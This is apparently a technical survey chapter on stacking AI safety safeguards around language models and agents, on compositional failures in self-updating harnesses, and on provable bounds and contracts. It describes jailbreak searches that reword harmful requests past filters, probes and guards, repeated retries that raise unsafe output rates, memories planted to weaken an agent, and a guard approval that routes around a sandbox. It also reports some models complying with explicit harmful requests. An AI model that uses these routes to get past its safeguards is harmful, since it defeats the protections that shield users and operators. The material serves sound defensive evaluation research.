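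Models' safety rankings may also change with the scaffold. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models' compliance with banking rules. qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant in a scaffold with a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). With 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold, the evidence that scaffolds affected the models differently was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

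Some scaffolds have no visible effect. *Enmo Safety* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same combined unsafe rate, 1.8%, with the final version of a safety scaffold as without one. The scaffold corrected three items and broke two others. However, the test used only 25 items from each benchmark, so it could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points.

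## Several safeguards in a row

Alotaibi and Ahmed, who applied the correlation formula to pairs of safeguards, also measured how seven safeguards perform separately and as an assembled stack.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They wanted a weak model because joint failures can only be measured if the safeguards sometimes fail. The safeguards ran in a fixed order:

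- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds improbable;
- a token-anomaly filter, which blocks text with unusual surface statistics;
- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activations at a middle and an early layer;
- a guard classifier, which checks both the request and the response;
- a refusal-priming prompt, which is a system prompt that encourages refusals;
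- a perturbation aggregator, which sends the model several slightly altered copies of the request, sorts the responses into refusals and answers, and returns one from the larger group.

The test used 100 harmful requests. For each safeguard, a search program reworded every request to get past that safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the whole search three times. They also gave each safeguard 100 harmless requests on matching subjects.

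| Safeguard | Harmful responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard made a large difference, and five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. Each search began with the rewordings that had already worked on the unprotected model and then made more attempts, so the two rates of 75% don't mean that those safeguards did harm.

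The scores depend heavily on how the test requests are worded. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the harmful requests as originally worded but none of the reworded ones.

### Three kinds of joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things people may mean by saying that two safeguards "fail together". Shared vulnerability means the same harmful request can get past each safeguard, perhaps in different wordings. Same-input failure means both safeguards miss exactly the same text, which is what the correlation formula for two safeguards describes. Stack failure means some wording gets a harmful response out of the assembled pipeline.

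Suppose one wording of a request gets past the likelihood filter but not the guard, and another gets past the guard but not the filter. The two safeguards share a vulnerability to this request, but neither wording gets past both. Safeguards can therefore have a high rate of shared vulnerability and a low rate of same-input failure. Stack failure differs from both because some safeguards alter the request or the model's instructions. A wording that works on each part separately may fail on the whole stack, and one that fails on a part tested alone may work on the whole stack.

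To measure same-input failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the 800 final wordings from one round of searches. The outcomes for the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything, so both returned the unprotected model's response all 800 times. The researchers could distinguish this from a shared blind spot only because they had also run the 800 wordings on the unprotected model.

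They repeated the study on Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses far more readily. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 wordings, but the outcomes were almost the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965), because most of the blocked wordings would have failed anyway. A high number of blocks may prevent little harm, as with the guard blocks that Zhang and colleagues counted.

### Six safeguards without the guard

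The guard did so much of the work that Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a stack without it. Multiplying the other six failure rates gives the independence estimate:

0.72 × 0.74 × 0.73 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14.

They also calculated an intersection estimate by counting the requests on which all six separate searches had succeeded. Then they ran the search against the assembled stack.

| Six safeguards | Harmful responses |
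|---|---|
| Independence estimate | 14% |
| Intersection estimate | 47% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% |

The independence estimate is too low by a factor of four. The main reason is that each of the six rates already includes the model's own refusals, not that the safeguards are correlated. Six safeguards that did nothing would each score 74%, and multiplying those scores would give 16%, although the pipeline would still fail 74% of the time. Nearly all of the predicted benefit comes from counting the model's refusals six times. A developer can avoid this by starting from 74% and applying each safeguard's proportional reduction. The aggregator, for example, lowers the rate to 0.65/0.74 of its former value. Applying all six reductions gives about 64%, much closer to the measured 57%, and the remaining difference could easily be chance.

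The intersection estimate is more accurate, but it still overstates the benefit of stacking. It predicted that six safeguards would lower the rate by 17 percentage points compared with the best single one. The assembled stack lowered it by only 7 points, less than half the predicted reduction. The estimate was too high in all three repetitions. Alotaibi and Ahmed also assembled four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

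With all six safeguards, Llama-2 gave harmful responses to 6.3% of requests, compared with an intersection estimate of 1.3%. With only the best single safeguard, the rate was 5.3%, so the other five added no measurable protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the gap comes from interactions between the safeguards. Their own control runs suggest another explanation, at least for part of it. The search is partly random, so two runs succeed on somewhat different requests even when nothing about the pipeline has changed. Two runs against the unprotected Vicuna had an average correlation of 0.62. By the correlation formula, both would succeed on about

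0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

of requests. An intersection estimate made from two runs on the same unprotected model would therefore fall 7 points below the model's actual rate. For the four pairs of safeguards, the gap between the estimate and the measured rate was 7 to 9 points. Intersecting six runs should lower the estimate further, so the 10-point gap for the six-safeguard stack may owe as much to random searches as to interactions. The same calculation for Llama-2 gives about 6% for two runs that each succeed on 15% of requests.

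This suggests a control, though the intersection estimate was too low whatever the cause. A developer who intersects results from a random search should also intersect several runs against the unprotected model, to see how far the method underestimates a known rate.

### Why the full stack could not settle the matter

With the guard included, the seven-safeguard stack gave harmful responses to 2.3% of requests. The intersection estimate was 1.7%, and the guard alone had a rate of 3.0%. There were too few failures to distinguish these figures, and any method that gave an estimate near zero would have looked accurate. The independence estimate, 0.14 × 0.03, or about 0.4%, was still too low by a factor of five.

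On Llama-2, the full stack produced no harmful responses in 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this as no success within their search budget, not as a failure rate of zero.

The stack's low rate may also be specific to the search method. The researchers ran another test in which a language model reworded the requests based on the target's replies. This method tried about a thirtieth as many wordings as the original search and did much worse against the unprotected model and the six weaker safeguards. But against the guard, it succeeded on 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the original search.

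### What the correlations do not show

The 0.62 correlation is also a baseline for judging whether two safeguards share a weakness. Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard, the correlation in vulnerability ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest exceeds the baseline by only 0.026, while the three estimates that make up the baseline range from 0.56 to 0.66. The data therefore give no reason to think that any of these pairs fails together more than two runs of the search would with no safeguard present.

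They also do not show that the safeguards are independent, since a correlation of 0.6 is far from zero. Much of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty between the requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation across the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Yang used the same adjustment on judges from different companies, and likewise could not separate difficult cases from other causes of joint failure.

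A developer therefore can't use these correlations to choose which safeguards to combine. The baseline also needs several runs. On Llama-2, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards had a higher one, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, with individual estimates from 0.17 to 0.50, and the comparison became too uncertain to use.

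### Harmless requests that no single safeguard refuses

False refusals provide clearer evidence of interaction. The seven safeguards, tested one at a time, refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests between them. If each safeguard only blocked text or passed it on unchanged, the assembled stack would refuse the same 60. It refused those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, for a total of 83. Random searching cannot explain this gap, because the harmless requests kept their original wording and the result was the same in all three repetitions.

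The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator seem to be responsible, because they change what the model generates. When they are tested separately, the model receives either an unaltered request with a warning or altered copies without one. In the stack, it receives altered text along with the encouragement to refuse, and may reject a request that it would have answered under either condition alone. The probes then read activations that these changes have already affected. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not remove the safeguards one by one, so it is unknown which combination caused the 23 refusals. The guard can't be essential to the effect, since the stack without it still refused 82 requests, compared with 56 for its members tested separately.

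Treating the safeguards' refusals as independent predicts a refusal rate of 81%, which is close to the measured 83% only by coincidence. The calculation counts the unprotected model's own 8% of refusals seven times, and counting them once lowers the estimate to about 68%. Overlap between the safeguards lowers it further to 60%, and the interactions raise it to 83%.

In this test, adding the six other safeguards to the guard raised false refusals from 26% to 83% without clearly reducing harmful responses, which went from 3% to 2%, a difference well within chance. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because the harmless requests in the test deliberately resembled harmful ones. The middle-layer probe, which the researchers had set to block about 1% of general instructions, blocked 26% of these requests. The full stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, which resemble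 harmful ones too.

Designers sometimes calculate a stack's false-refusal rate without running it. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots with seven layers, combines estimated rates for each layer and gets 7.8%, assuming the layers are independent. It calls that rate unacceptable for a public service and proposes that a flag from one layer should only raise a risk score, which brings the calculated rate below 3%. Both figures assume that the layers do not change one another's behaviour, so only an end-to-end test could confirm them.

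Stacking safeguards does not always add false alarms. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, combined four defences that protect an agent's stored memories from planted text, and ran them on ordinary conversations with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Neither the individual defences nor all four together detectably reduced accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Only the extra computation added up. The two defences that call a model increased token use by 1.5% and 3.0% separately, and by 4.5% together. But the defences hardly ever acted. Two never did, and a third blocked nine of 2,250 messages. Bhowmik warns that the same defences might interact on traffic that triggers them more often.

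### Stacks of guards and newer models

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two small models from 2023, with the safeguards in one order, and used single requests instead of conversations. They point out that the same seven safeguards in a different order would be a different system. Several of the safeguards were close to useless in the test, so the results may be weak evidence about stacks in which every safeguard works.

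Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of stronger guards on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 against five kinds of attack. They reported the average percentage by which each combination lowered the attacks' success. The share of attack success that remained is 100% minus that percentage, and one can compare it with the product of the shares that remained with each guard alone.

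| Combination | Remaining, by multiplication | Remaining, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Two input guards | 13.8% | 17.7% |
| Two output guards | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| Three output guards | 3.2% | 13.3% |
| The two input guards and two output guards | 2.9% | 5.4% |

The last row multiplies the measured results of the two pairs above it. All the figures are averages over several attacks and two models, so this is only a rough test of independence. Still, multiplication underestimates attack success in every case. The gap is largest for the three output guards, which left four times the predicted attack success. Results were closer to the prediction with guards on both sides of the model, perhaps because input and output guards check different text.

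Three of the combinations also worked on newer models. The largest, which has two input guards, a safety system prompt and three output guards, lowered attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also raised false refusals from zero to about 8% on 250 harmless requests, many of which look harmful. A lighter pair of input guards lowered attack success by 90.4% and 84.8% on the same models, with false refusals of 1.2%.

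The 8% is far below Alotaibi and Ahmed's 83%, even though the combination includes a system prompt that changes the generation, so such prompts evidently do not always cause a sharp rise in refusals. The newer models refused none of these harmless requests to begin with, and Luo and Han had already discarded combinations that made responses much less useful. They had also chosen attacks that succeeded against unprotected models and did not adapt them to the stack, so a determined attacker might do better. They selected the best defences at each stage before combining the stages, which they acknowledge could miss two mediocre defences that work well together.

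### Defences that weaken one another

Developers also build defences into the base model by training it further, for instance to refuse harmful requests, forget private data or rely less on stereotypes. Such a defence can have unintended effects on other risks. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed these side effects in machine learning generally and found that a defence against one risk can make a model more or less susceptible to others.

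Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested what happens when a developer applies two defences one after the other. They used six defences (two each for safety, privacy and fairness) on six models with one to eight billion parameters, which gave 144 ordered pairs of defences with different aims. If S₀ is the first risk before any defence, S₁ the same risk after the first defence and S₂ after the second, then

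share of the first gain undone = (S₂ − S₁) / (S₀ − S₁).

On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, safety training with a method called DPO lowered the unsafe response rate from about 65% to 46.7%. A second round of training successfully made the model forget private data, but it also raised the unsafe response rate to 51.0%, undoing 23% of the first round's improvement.

In 57 of the 144 cases, the second defence reduced the risk it targeted, but the risk targeted by the first defence rose again. Meng and colleagues ran each pair only once, so another training run might give a different count. But some patterns were consistent across all six models. On each one, a safety training method called CAT undid between 30% and 72% of the gain from one fairness defence.

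Most effects were harder to predict from the defences alone. The combination that undid 23% of the safety gain on Llama-3.2-1B undid 70% on Gemma-2-2B, but on Gemma-7B it lowered the unsafe response rate from 26.7% to 14.4%. The order of the defences also mattered. On Llama-3.2-1B, a different forgetting method undid 31% of DPO's safety gain when applied after DPO, but applying DPO second slightly strengthened the privacy protection. A supplier's safety score for a base model may therefore not hold after a privacy or fairness update, even if the update worked as intended.

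## Failures that appear only when two or three components meet

A privacy update that raises a model's unsafe response rate does so immediately, so a safety test after the update would reveal the increase. Other updates pass such a test and cause harm only when combined with a second update that is also harmless on its own.

Suppose an office assistant lets members of an authorised group use the bank accounts it knows about. One update to its prompt adds Bob to the group, and a separate update to its memory adds a bank account. The first update alone gives Bob no account to open, and the second alone leaves him unauthorised. Together, they let him open the account even though nobody decided to give him access.

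This invented example comes from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who counted guard blocks. A harness is the software around a model that holds its memory, prompts, tools and reusable procedures, called skills. Some agents now update their own harnesses from experience and keep the changes for later tasks.

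### Testing two updates separately and together

For each user request, Zhang and colleagues took two updates to different parts of the harness and tested the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A case was eligible only if the agent acted safely in the first three tests and could still do the user's task with either update alone. They counted a case as a compositional failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates, and if its tool calls and their effects indicated that the violation depended on having both.

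The four tests fill the four cells of an interaction table. The choice of scale doesn't matter here because the first three cells have no failures, so adding and multiplying both predict none in the fourth.

Existing self-improvement methods produced the updates, with no attacker involved. The base model was always Qwen3-32B, an open model. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

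| Benchmark | Cases tested | Eligible | Failures | Share of eligible cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% | 3.7% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Among eligible cases, the highest failure rate is twelve times the lowest, but it is based on two failures in eleven cases. Its 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 52%.

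The eligibility rule also affects the comparison. Only about a quarter of the AgentDojo cases met it, compared with 91% on Agent Security Bench, where the researchers had already discarded 61 of 235 sets of updates in a first screening. The three rates are much closer when calculated as shares of all cases tested.

The tasks differed too. The Agent Security Bench cases covered 47 tasks in ten occupations, including law, medicine and system administration. All the AgentDojo cases were variants of a single banking request to calculate a refund. They also drew on only one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool update. Every pair included the same tool update, and the researchers tried each pair on 60 versions of the request, so a single bad pair could have produced all 22 failures. Zhang and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems.

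### Three updates at once

Testing every pair of updates would still miss some failures. Zhang and colleagues also tested sets of three updates. A set was eligible only if the agent was safe and useful with none of the updates, with each one alone and with each pair. With all three, the agent failed in 15 of 138 eligible sets on AgentDojo (10.9%) and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench (0.5%). Agent-SafetyBench had only nine eligible sets, too few to analyse.

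A developer who tested every pair of updates in those 18 sets would have found nothing wrong, which is a reason to test three-way combinations as well.

### What the experiment leaves unsettled

Language models often respond differently to the same request, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 1.5% of runs, whatever updates it has. Of the cases that were safe in the first three runs, 1.5% would then fail in the fourth by chance. This matches the rate on Agent Security Bench without any interaction between updates. The researchers' inspection of tool calls makes chance a less likely explanation, but running each combination several times would have been a stronger check. The same problem affects the three-way results, where a set needs seven safe runs to be eligible.

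Another limitation is that the experiment used only one base model. A different model might detect that nobody had asked it to use the new tool, or might fail more often. The experiment shows that ordinary updates can pass separate checks and fail together, at least with this model, but its failure rates are not suitable for predicting those of another system.

The effect may not require two different kinds of component. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an attack that gives an agent several individually harmless experiences to remember. Recalling them together weakens the agent's safety.

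### A proof that safe parts can have an unsafe union

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses a simple model of capabilities, meaning things a system can do or has access to, to prove that such failures are possible. Each rule has the form "a system with all the capabilities in S also gains those in T". The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is A plus everything gained by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

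The theorem states that two sets can each be safe when their union is not. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

In the bank example, u₁ is Bob's membership of the group, u₂ is the group's access to the account, and f is Bob's access to it.

The failure depends on a rule that requires two capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, any forbidden capability would trace back, step by step, to a single starting capability. Whichever of the two original sets contained that capability would already have been unsafe.

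The proof is correct, but the phenomenon was already known. Spera acknowledges this and cites earlier work in logic and on Petri nets (a model of concurrent processes), as well as decades of security research on how attackers combine permissions. In *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera restates the theorem as a property of Datalog, a long-established language for database rules.

The example above contradicts another of the paper's theorems, which states that the benefit of adding capabilities always diminishes. Adding u₁ or u₂ alone to an empty set gains one capability, but adding both gains three, when diminishing benefits would allow at most two. The paper's guarantees for a method of choosing capabilities one at a time rely on this theorem, so they are less reliable than the results discussed earlier.

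Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's verification methods. That commercial interest is a reason for caution about the broader claims for the methods, but it doesn't affect a proof that anyone can check by hand.

The model also assumes that extra capabilities can never make a system safer, so every subset of a safe set is also safe. This doesn't hold for a pipeline with a guard, because removing the guard increases harm. The theorem therefore fits combinations of tools and permissions better than the interactions between models and guards described earlier.

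### How often dangerous combinations occur

A proof that something can happen does not show how often it does. Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks and found that 42.6% included a step that depended on two or more earlier results together. But these were ordinary dependencies, such as needing both flight and hotel search results before optimising the price of a trip, and Spera does not present them as safety failures.

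Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, come closer to an estimate for real components. They downloaded 1,520 skills for AI agents from a public registry called ClawHub and used text-matching software to identify what each could do. They listed ten dangerous combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. None of 651 skills had a dangerous combination on its own, but 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills did.

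Most of these matches were false alarms. A human auditor examined 200 of them, and Wang and colleagues estimate from the results that about 18% of all matches were real risks. If matches within the same pair tend to be right or wrong together, roughly 4% of all pairs would carry a real risk. The auditor worked alone and saw two language models' verdicts before deciding, so the estimate could be biased.

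An agent may have skills that are dangerous in combination and still not use them for harm. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request and varied only the skills described in their prompts. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with a dangerous pair, so the dangerous pair did not make them more compliant. In a separate test with tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the whole harmful task in all nine trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

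However, the request in those tests was explicit, so the tests do not show whether a dangerous pair might lead an agent to do harm that nobody asked for, the kind of failure Zhang and colleagues studied.

### Feature interaction in telephone networks

Telephone engineers had the same problem decades earlier and called it feature interaction. A feature is an addition to a basic service, such as call forwarding. Developers usually built and tested features in isolation, even though customers used them together (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003, *Feature interaction*). Suppose Alice has blocked her phone from calling Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. If Alice calls Bob, either the call reaches Carol despite Alice's block, or it doesn't and Bob's forwarding fails. Each feature works as designed on its own, and the two belong to different customers, so testing each customer's phone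 separately would not reveal the conflict.

Some of these interactions exposed private information. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a man who corresponds anonymously through an email forwarding service. He sets up an automatic holiday reply, which goes to his correspondent from his real address. The forwarding service and the automatic reply would each pass if tested alone.

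Calder and colleagues define feature interaction in a way that also fits language-model pipelines. Suppose feature F₁ has property φ₁ and feature F₂ has property φ₂ when each runs alone. The features interact if the combined system does not have both properties. In the tests on agent updates, both properties were that the agent acts safely on the given request.

Zave emphasises that some interactions are useful, and that managing interactions means preventing the bad ones while allowing the good ones. A test therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes in behaviour are unsafe, because flagging every change would raise many false alarms.

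After a decade of research, Calder and colleagues concluded that engineers understood feature interaction much better but had not solved it. They expected it wherever independently developed components work together. In their example, a car unlocks its doors after a collision so that passengers can escape, but a thief could also open the car by hitting its front while it is parked. They argued that standard data formats would not prevent such conflicts, because components also need specifications of what they do, and these are hard to write. A contract that states what each component assumes and guarantees is one such specification.

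### Checking only the combinations an update can affect

The telephone researchers could not test every combination of features either. Many first filtered out combinations that were unlikely to conflict, then examined the rest in detail. Others detected conflicts while the network was running. This also worked for features whose makers kept the details secret, but it slowed the system down.

Zhang and colleagues combine both approaches. If an agent's memory, prompts and tools each have ten stored items, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples that draw on different components. One new item adds 120 combinations. The researchers keep a record of which items have interacted or plausibly could, rather than checking every combination. When an update adds an item, software looks at the part of the record closest to that item and proposes new combinations, and a small language model discards the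 implausible ones. A safety checker examines an agent's action only if all the items in a recorded combination are in use, and can block the action before it takes effect.

The table compares this method with three alternatives on the eligible pairs.

| Method | Failures left on AgentDojo | On Agent-SafetyBench | On Agent Security Bench | Added seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 22 | 2 | 19 | 0 |
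| Checking every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 81–140 |
| Retesting the whole harness after each update | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77–138 |
| Retesting selected behaviour after each update | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17–34 |
| Checking recorded combinations | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20–33 |

Checking recorded combinations prevented nearly as many failures as checking every action, although it examined only 20% to 34% of them. The remaining failure rate among eligible cases was at most 1.3%. Retesting the whole harness left more failures because a combination can stay inactive during the test and become active on a later task.

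The safety checker used the benchmark's own criterion for failure. A developer has no such ready-made criterion for a new application, so a real checker would probably miss more failures. The method also cannot catch a failure caused by a combination missing from its record. When the researchers searched a smaller part of the record after each update, four failures remained on AgentDojo instead of two. Searching a larger part still left two and raised the share of actions checked from 34% to 48%.

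Agents with this method completed 55% to 63% of the eligible tasks, slightly more than with the alternatives. But Zhang and colleagues give no completion rate without any checking, so it is also unclear how much the checks reduce the agents' usefulness to ordinary users.

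## When component results do carry over

Despite these interactions, some results measured on one component support conclusions about the whole pipeline. Each conclusion depends on a condition that a developer can state in advance and sometimes check.

### Scores measured on a part's real inputs

If testers measured a part on what the earlier parts let through, its score carries over exactly, by the chain rule. This saves work when only the last part changes. In the earlier example, 10,000 harmful requests led to 150 unsafe responses, and the output guard missed 45 of them. A developer who kept the 150 responses can test a new output guard on them without running the model again. If the new guard misses 15, the pipeline's unsafe response rate falls from 0.45% to 0.15%.

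Replacing an earlier part takes more testing. A new input guard passes some requests that the old one blocked, and the developer has no stored responses to those. A new retriever can change the model's input for every request, which makes all the stored responses out of date.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, applies the same rule to the severity of harm. It multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by the average severity of its responses when it complies. The two factors don't need to be independent, because the average covers only those responses. However, service providers' filters changed how the models ranked, so each result applies to a model as served by a particular provider.

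Conditional scores can also rest on very few cases. In *SentryBench* (2026), a test of agents for public-safety work, a content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform blocked 11 to 15 attack prompts per condition before GPT-5 received them. None of the remaining attacks succeeded, but that result came from as few as 12 runs. The result also applies only with that filter in place, because the test didn't show how GPT-5 would have handled the blocked prompts.

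### Filters that only block

Some filters either deliver a response unchanged or replace it with a harmless refusal, and do nothing else. Adding such a filter to a fixed system cannot raise its unsafe response rate. Every harmful response that reaches the user through the filter would also have reached the user without it, so

P(harm with the filter) ≤ P(harm without the filter).

The same is true of an input guard that refuses a request before the model runs. The bound holds for any number of such filters, no matter how inaccurate they are or how much their failures overlap. When Llama-3-8B is given documents, the upper bound is the 9.2% measured with those documents, not the 0.3% measured without them.

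The bound applies to the true rates, so measured rates can exceed it by chance. For example, Pixtral-12B's measured rate was one percentage point higher with a guard that received only harmless text than with no guard. A faulty judge can also make the bound too low. In the study of seven safeguards, the judge model refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that counting these as harmless would have understated each safeguard's harmful response rate by 7 to 9 percentage points.

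In some applications, failing to respond is dangerous. The filter in *SentryBench* also blocked some real emergencies, so the assembled system failed to act more often than the model alone did. The bound on unsafe responses does not cover harm from failing to act.

### Retries, rewrites and relaxed models

Many pipelines try again when a guard blocks a response. For one particular request, let p be the chance that the model's response is unsafe, m the chance that the guard misses an unsafe response, and f the chance that it flags a safe one. With a single attempt, the user receives a harmful response with probability pm. If the pipeline keeps generating responses until one passes, the probability becomes

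pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Suppose p is 90%, m is 10% and f is 5%. A single attempt delivers an unsafe response 9% of the time, and unlimited retries deliver one 49% of the time. Retries can therefore raise the pipeline's rate above the one measured without them, but it stays below the model's own rate, here 90%, whenever the guard passes safe responses more often than unsafe ones.

Retrying after a refusal can push the unsafe rate above even the model's bound. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, answers it unsafely 5% of the time and answers it safely 5% of the time, software that repeats the request until it gets an answer raises the unsafe rate from 5% to 50%. Users can also retry, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found low success rates for single attempts at harmful requests, but by manual inspection about 42% of 50 requests succeeded at least once in 100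 attempts. An upstream score is a valid bound for such users only if it was measured with the same number of attempts.

In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), a guard checks each completed claim in a response, and the software deletes a flagged claim and generates another. They state that, under certain assumptions, this produces the same mix of responses as discarding whole responses until one passes. A simple example that meets their assumptions contradicts this. Suppose half of a model's responses open with sentence A and half with sentence B, and the guard flags 90% of the continuations after A and none after B. Discarding whole responses leaves A at the start of about 9% of those delivered, but replacing only the second sentence leaves it at the start of 50%. If the guard's misses mostly follow A, the second method delivers more harmful responses.

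The bound also does not apply to safeguards that rewrite a request or add a warning, because the model may then give responses it would not have given to the original request. It does not apply to pipelines that send flagged requests to a second model, as most interfaces of Claude Fable 5.1 do, because a bound for those pipelines has to include the second model's unsafe responses.

A guard's approval can also make new actions possible. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes an agent that runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access. If the guard approves a network request that the sandbox would block, even by mistake, the surrounding software sends the request itself.

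Finally, developers may make the model less strict after adding a guard, to reduce false refusals. Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests unsafely. The developer adds a guard that misses 30% of the model's unsafe responses, then removes the safety instructions from the system prompt, which raises the model's unsafe rate to 10%. If the guard's miss rate stays the same, the pipeline's unsafe rate is 3%, above the original 2%. The valid upper bound on the pipeline's rate is now the model's new rate, 10%.

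### Contracts between parts

An assume-guarantee contract guarantees a property of a component's output if the input meets a stated assumption. If each component's guarantee implies the next component's assumption, the last guarantee holds whenever the first assumption does. Computer scientists have used this rule since the 1980s to verify large programs piece by piece.

A company might use an assistant to answer employees' questions from its internal documents and require that no response reveal a document the employee is not allowed to read.

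| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in service | Nobody has stolen the user's credentials | The request carries the user's true identity |
| Retriever | The identity is true | It returns only documents the user may read |
| Template | The user may read every document it receives | The model's input contains no other documents |
| Base model | Its input contains no other documents | Its response reveals no other documents |

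The model can meet its contract without any safety training, as long as the company did not train it on the private documents and it has no other way to access them. A user who tricks it into ignoring its instructions still can't extract a document it never received.

Real parts sometimes break their contracts, but the chance that the pipeline fails is at most the sum of the chances that each part breaks its guarantee while its assumption holds. If the sign-in service misidentifies the user in 0.01% of requests, the retriever returns a forbidden document in 0.1%, and the other parts never fail, then at most 0.11% of requests can expose a document. This bound holds even if the failures are not independent.

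The guarantee covers only documents that pass through the retriever. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out that access controls on retrieval do not protect secrets that a developer puts in the system prompt, so they recommend testing privacy end to end.

### Why "harmless text" is hard to put in a contract

A developer might want a similar contract for harmful content, under which the model's response will be harmless if every retrieved document is harmless. In An and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses despite harmless documents in 7.9% of cases, partly because a harmless document can help with a harmful request. The developer could strengthen the assumption to require that the documents not lead this model to a harmful response to this request. But checking that means running the model and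 judging its response, which the contract was meant to avoid.

Whether a request is harmful can also depend on facts that the text doesn't contain. A locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question about a lock, and both can claim to be locksmiths. A guard that receives only the text can't tell them apart. If it passes 90% of these requests from locksmiths, it also passes 90% from burglars, so its false alarm rate (10%) and miss rate (90%) add up to 100%.

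*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* proves a general version of this limit. For tasks with both good and bad uses, a safeguard that relies only on context an attacker can copy cannot be reliable and still leave the model useful. A better benchmark score may therefore add little protection if the benchmark's harmful requests lack the context that real attackers would copy. The paper proposes adding trusted credentials that are hard to copy and that predict how the person will use the answer.

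Measurements of guards can still be useful even if detectors provably make infinitely many errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) discusses a proof of this and explains that it sets no minimum for the average error rate, so the errors could still be a tiny share of real traffic. The paper also distinguishes proving a guarantee under stated assumptions from justifying an application's reliance on it.

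### Access rules enforced in code

Contracts work better for access rights, because a program can look up whether a user may open a file. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) analyses a system in which a layer of hand-written rules overrides a trained model's decisions on access requests. The layer never grants a request that its rules forbid, and it does not change the rate of unsafe grants on other requests. Both results assume that every request passes through the layer and that the layer recognises forbidden requests without error.

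The layer therefore helps only with requests that someone has thought to forbid, and adding more rules can cause mistakes. Written policies usually describe one restriction at a time, but software often grants access if any rule allows it. For example, a policy may bar interns from opening payroll files, while another rule gives access to everyone on the payroll project. A rule copied from the first policy would wrongly lock out an intern on that project.

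Permissions and requests can also change between the check and the action. *AID-Guard* (2026) removed the check at the moment of action and found that requests altered after approval had unsafe effects. *When Does Authorization End?* (2026) delays approved work, changes the permission, and checks whether the old work still takes effect. In the company assistant, a response might use a file that the retriever fetched just before the user lost access to it.

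The rules also have to be enforced in code. *False Floors* (2026) argues that text planted by an attacker can change a classifier's prediction but cannot rewrite an enforced policy. In its tests, no attack succeeded in 130 runs under any of four policies, such as denying network access. But the released software includes no code to enforce the policies, so the agent may have read them and declined to act.

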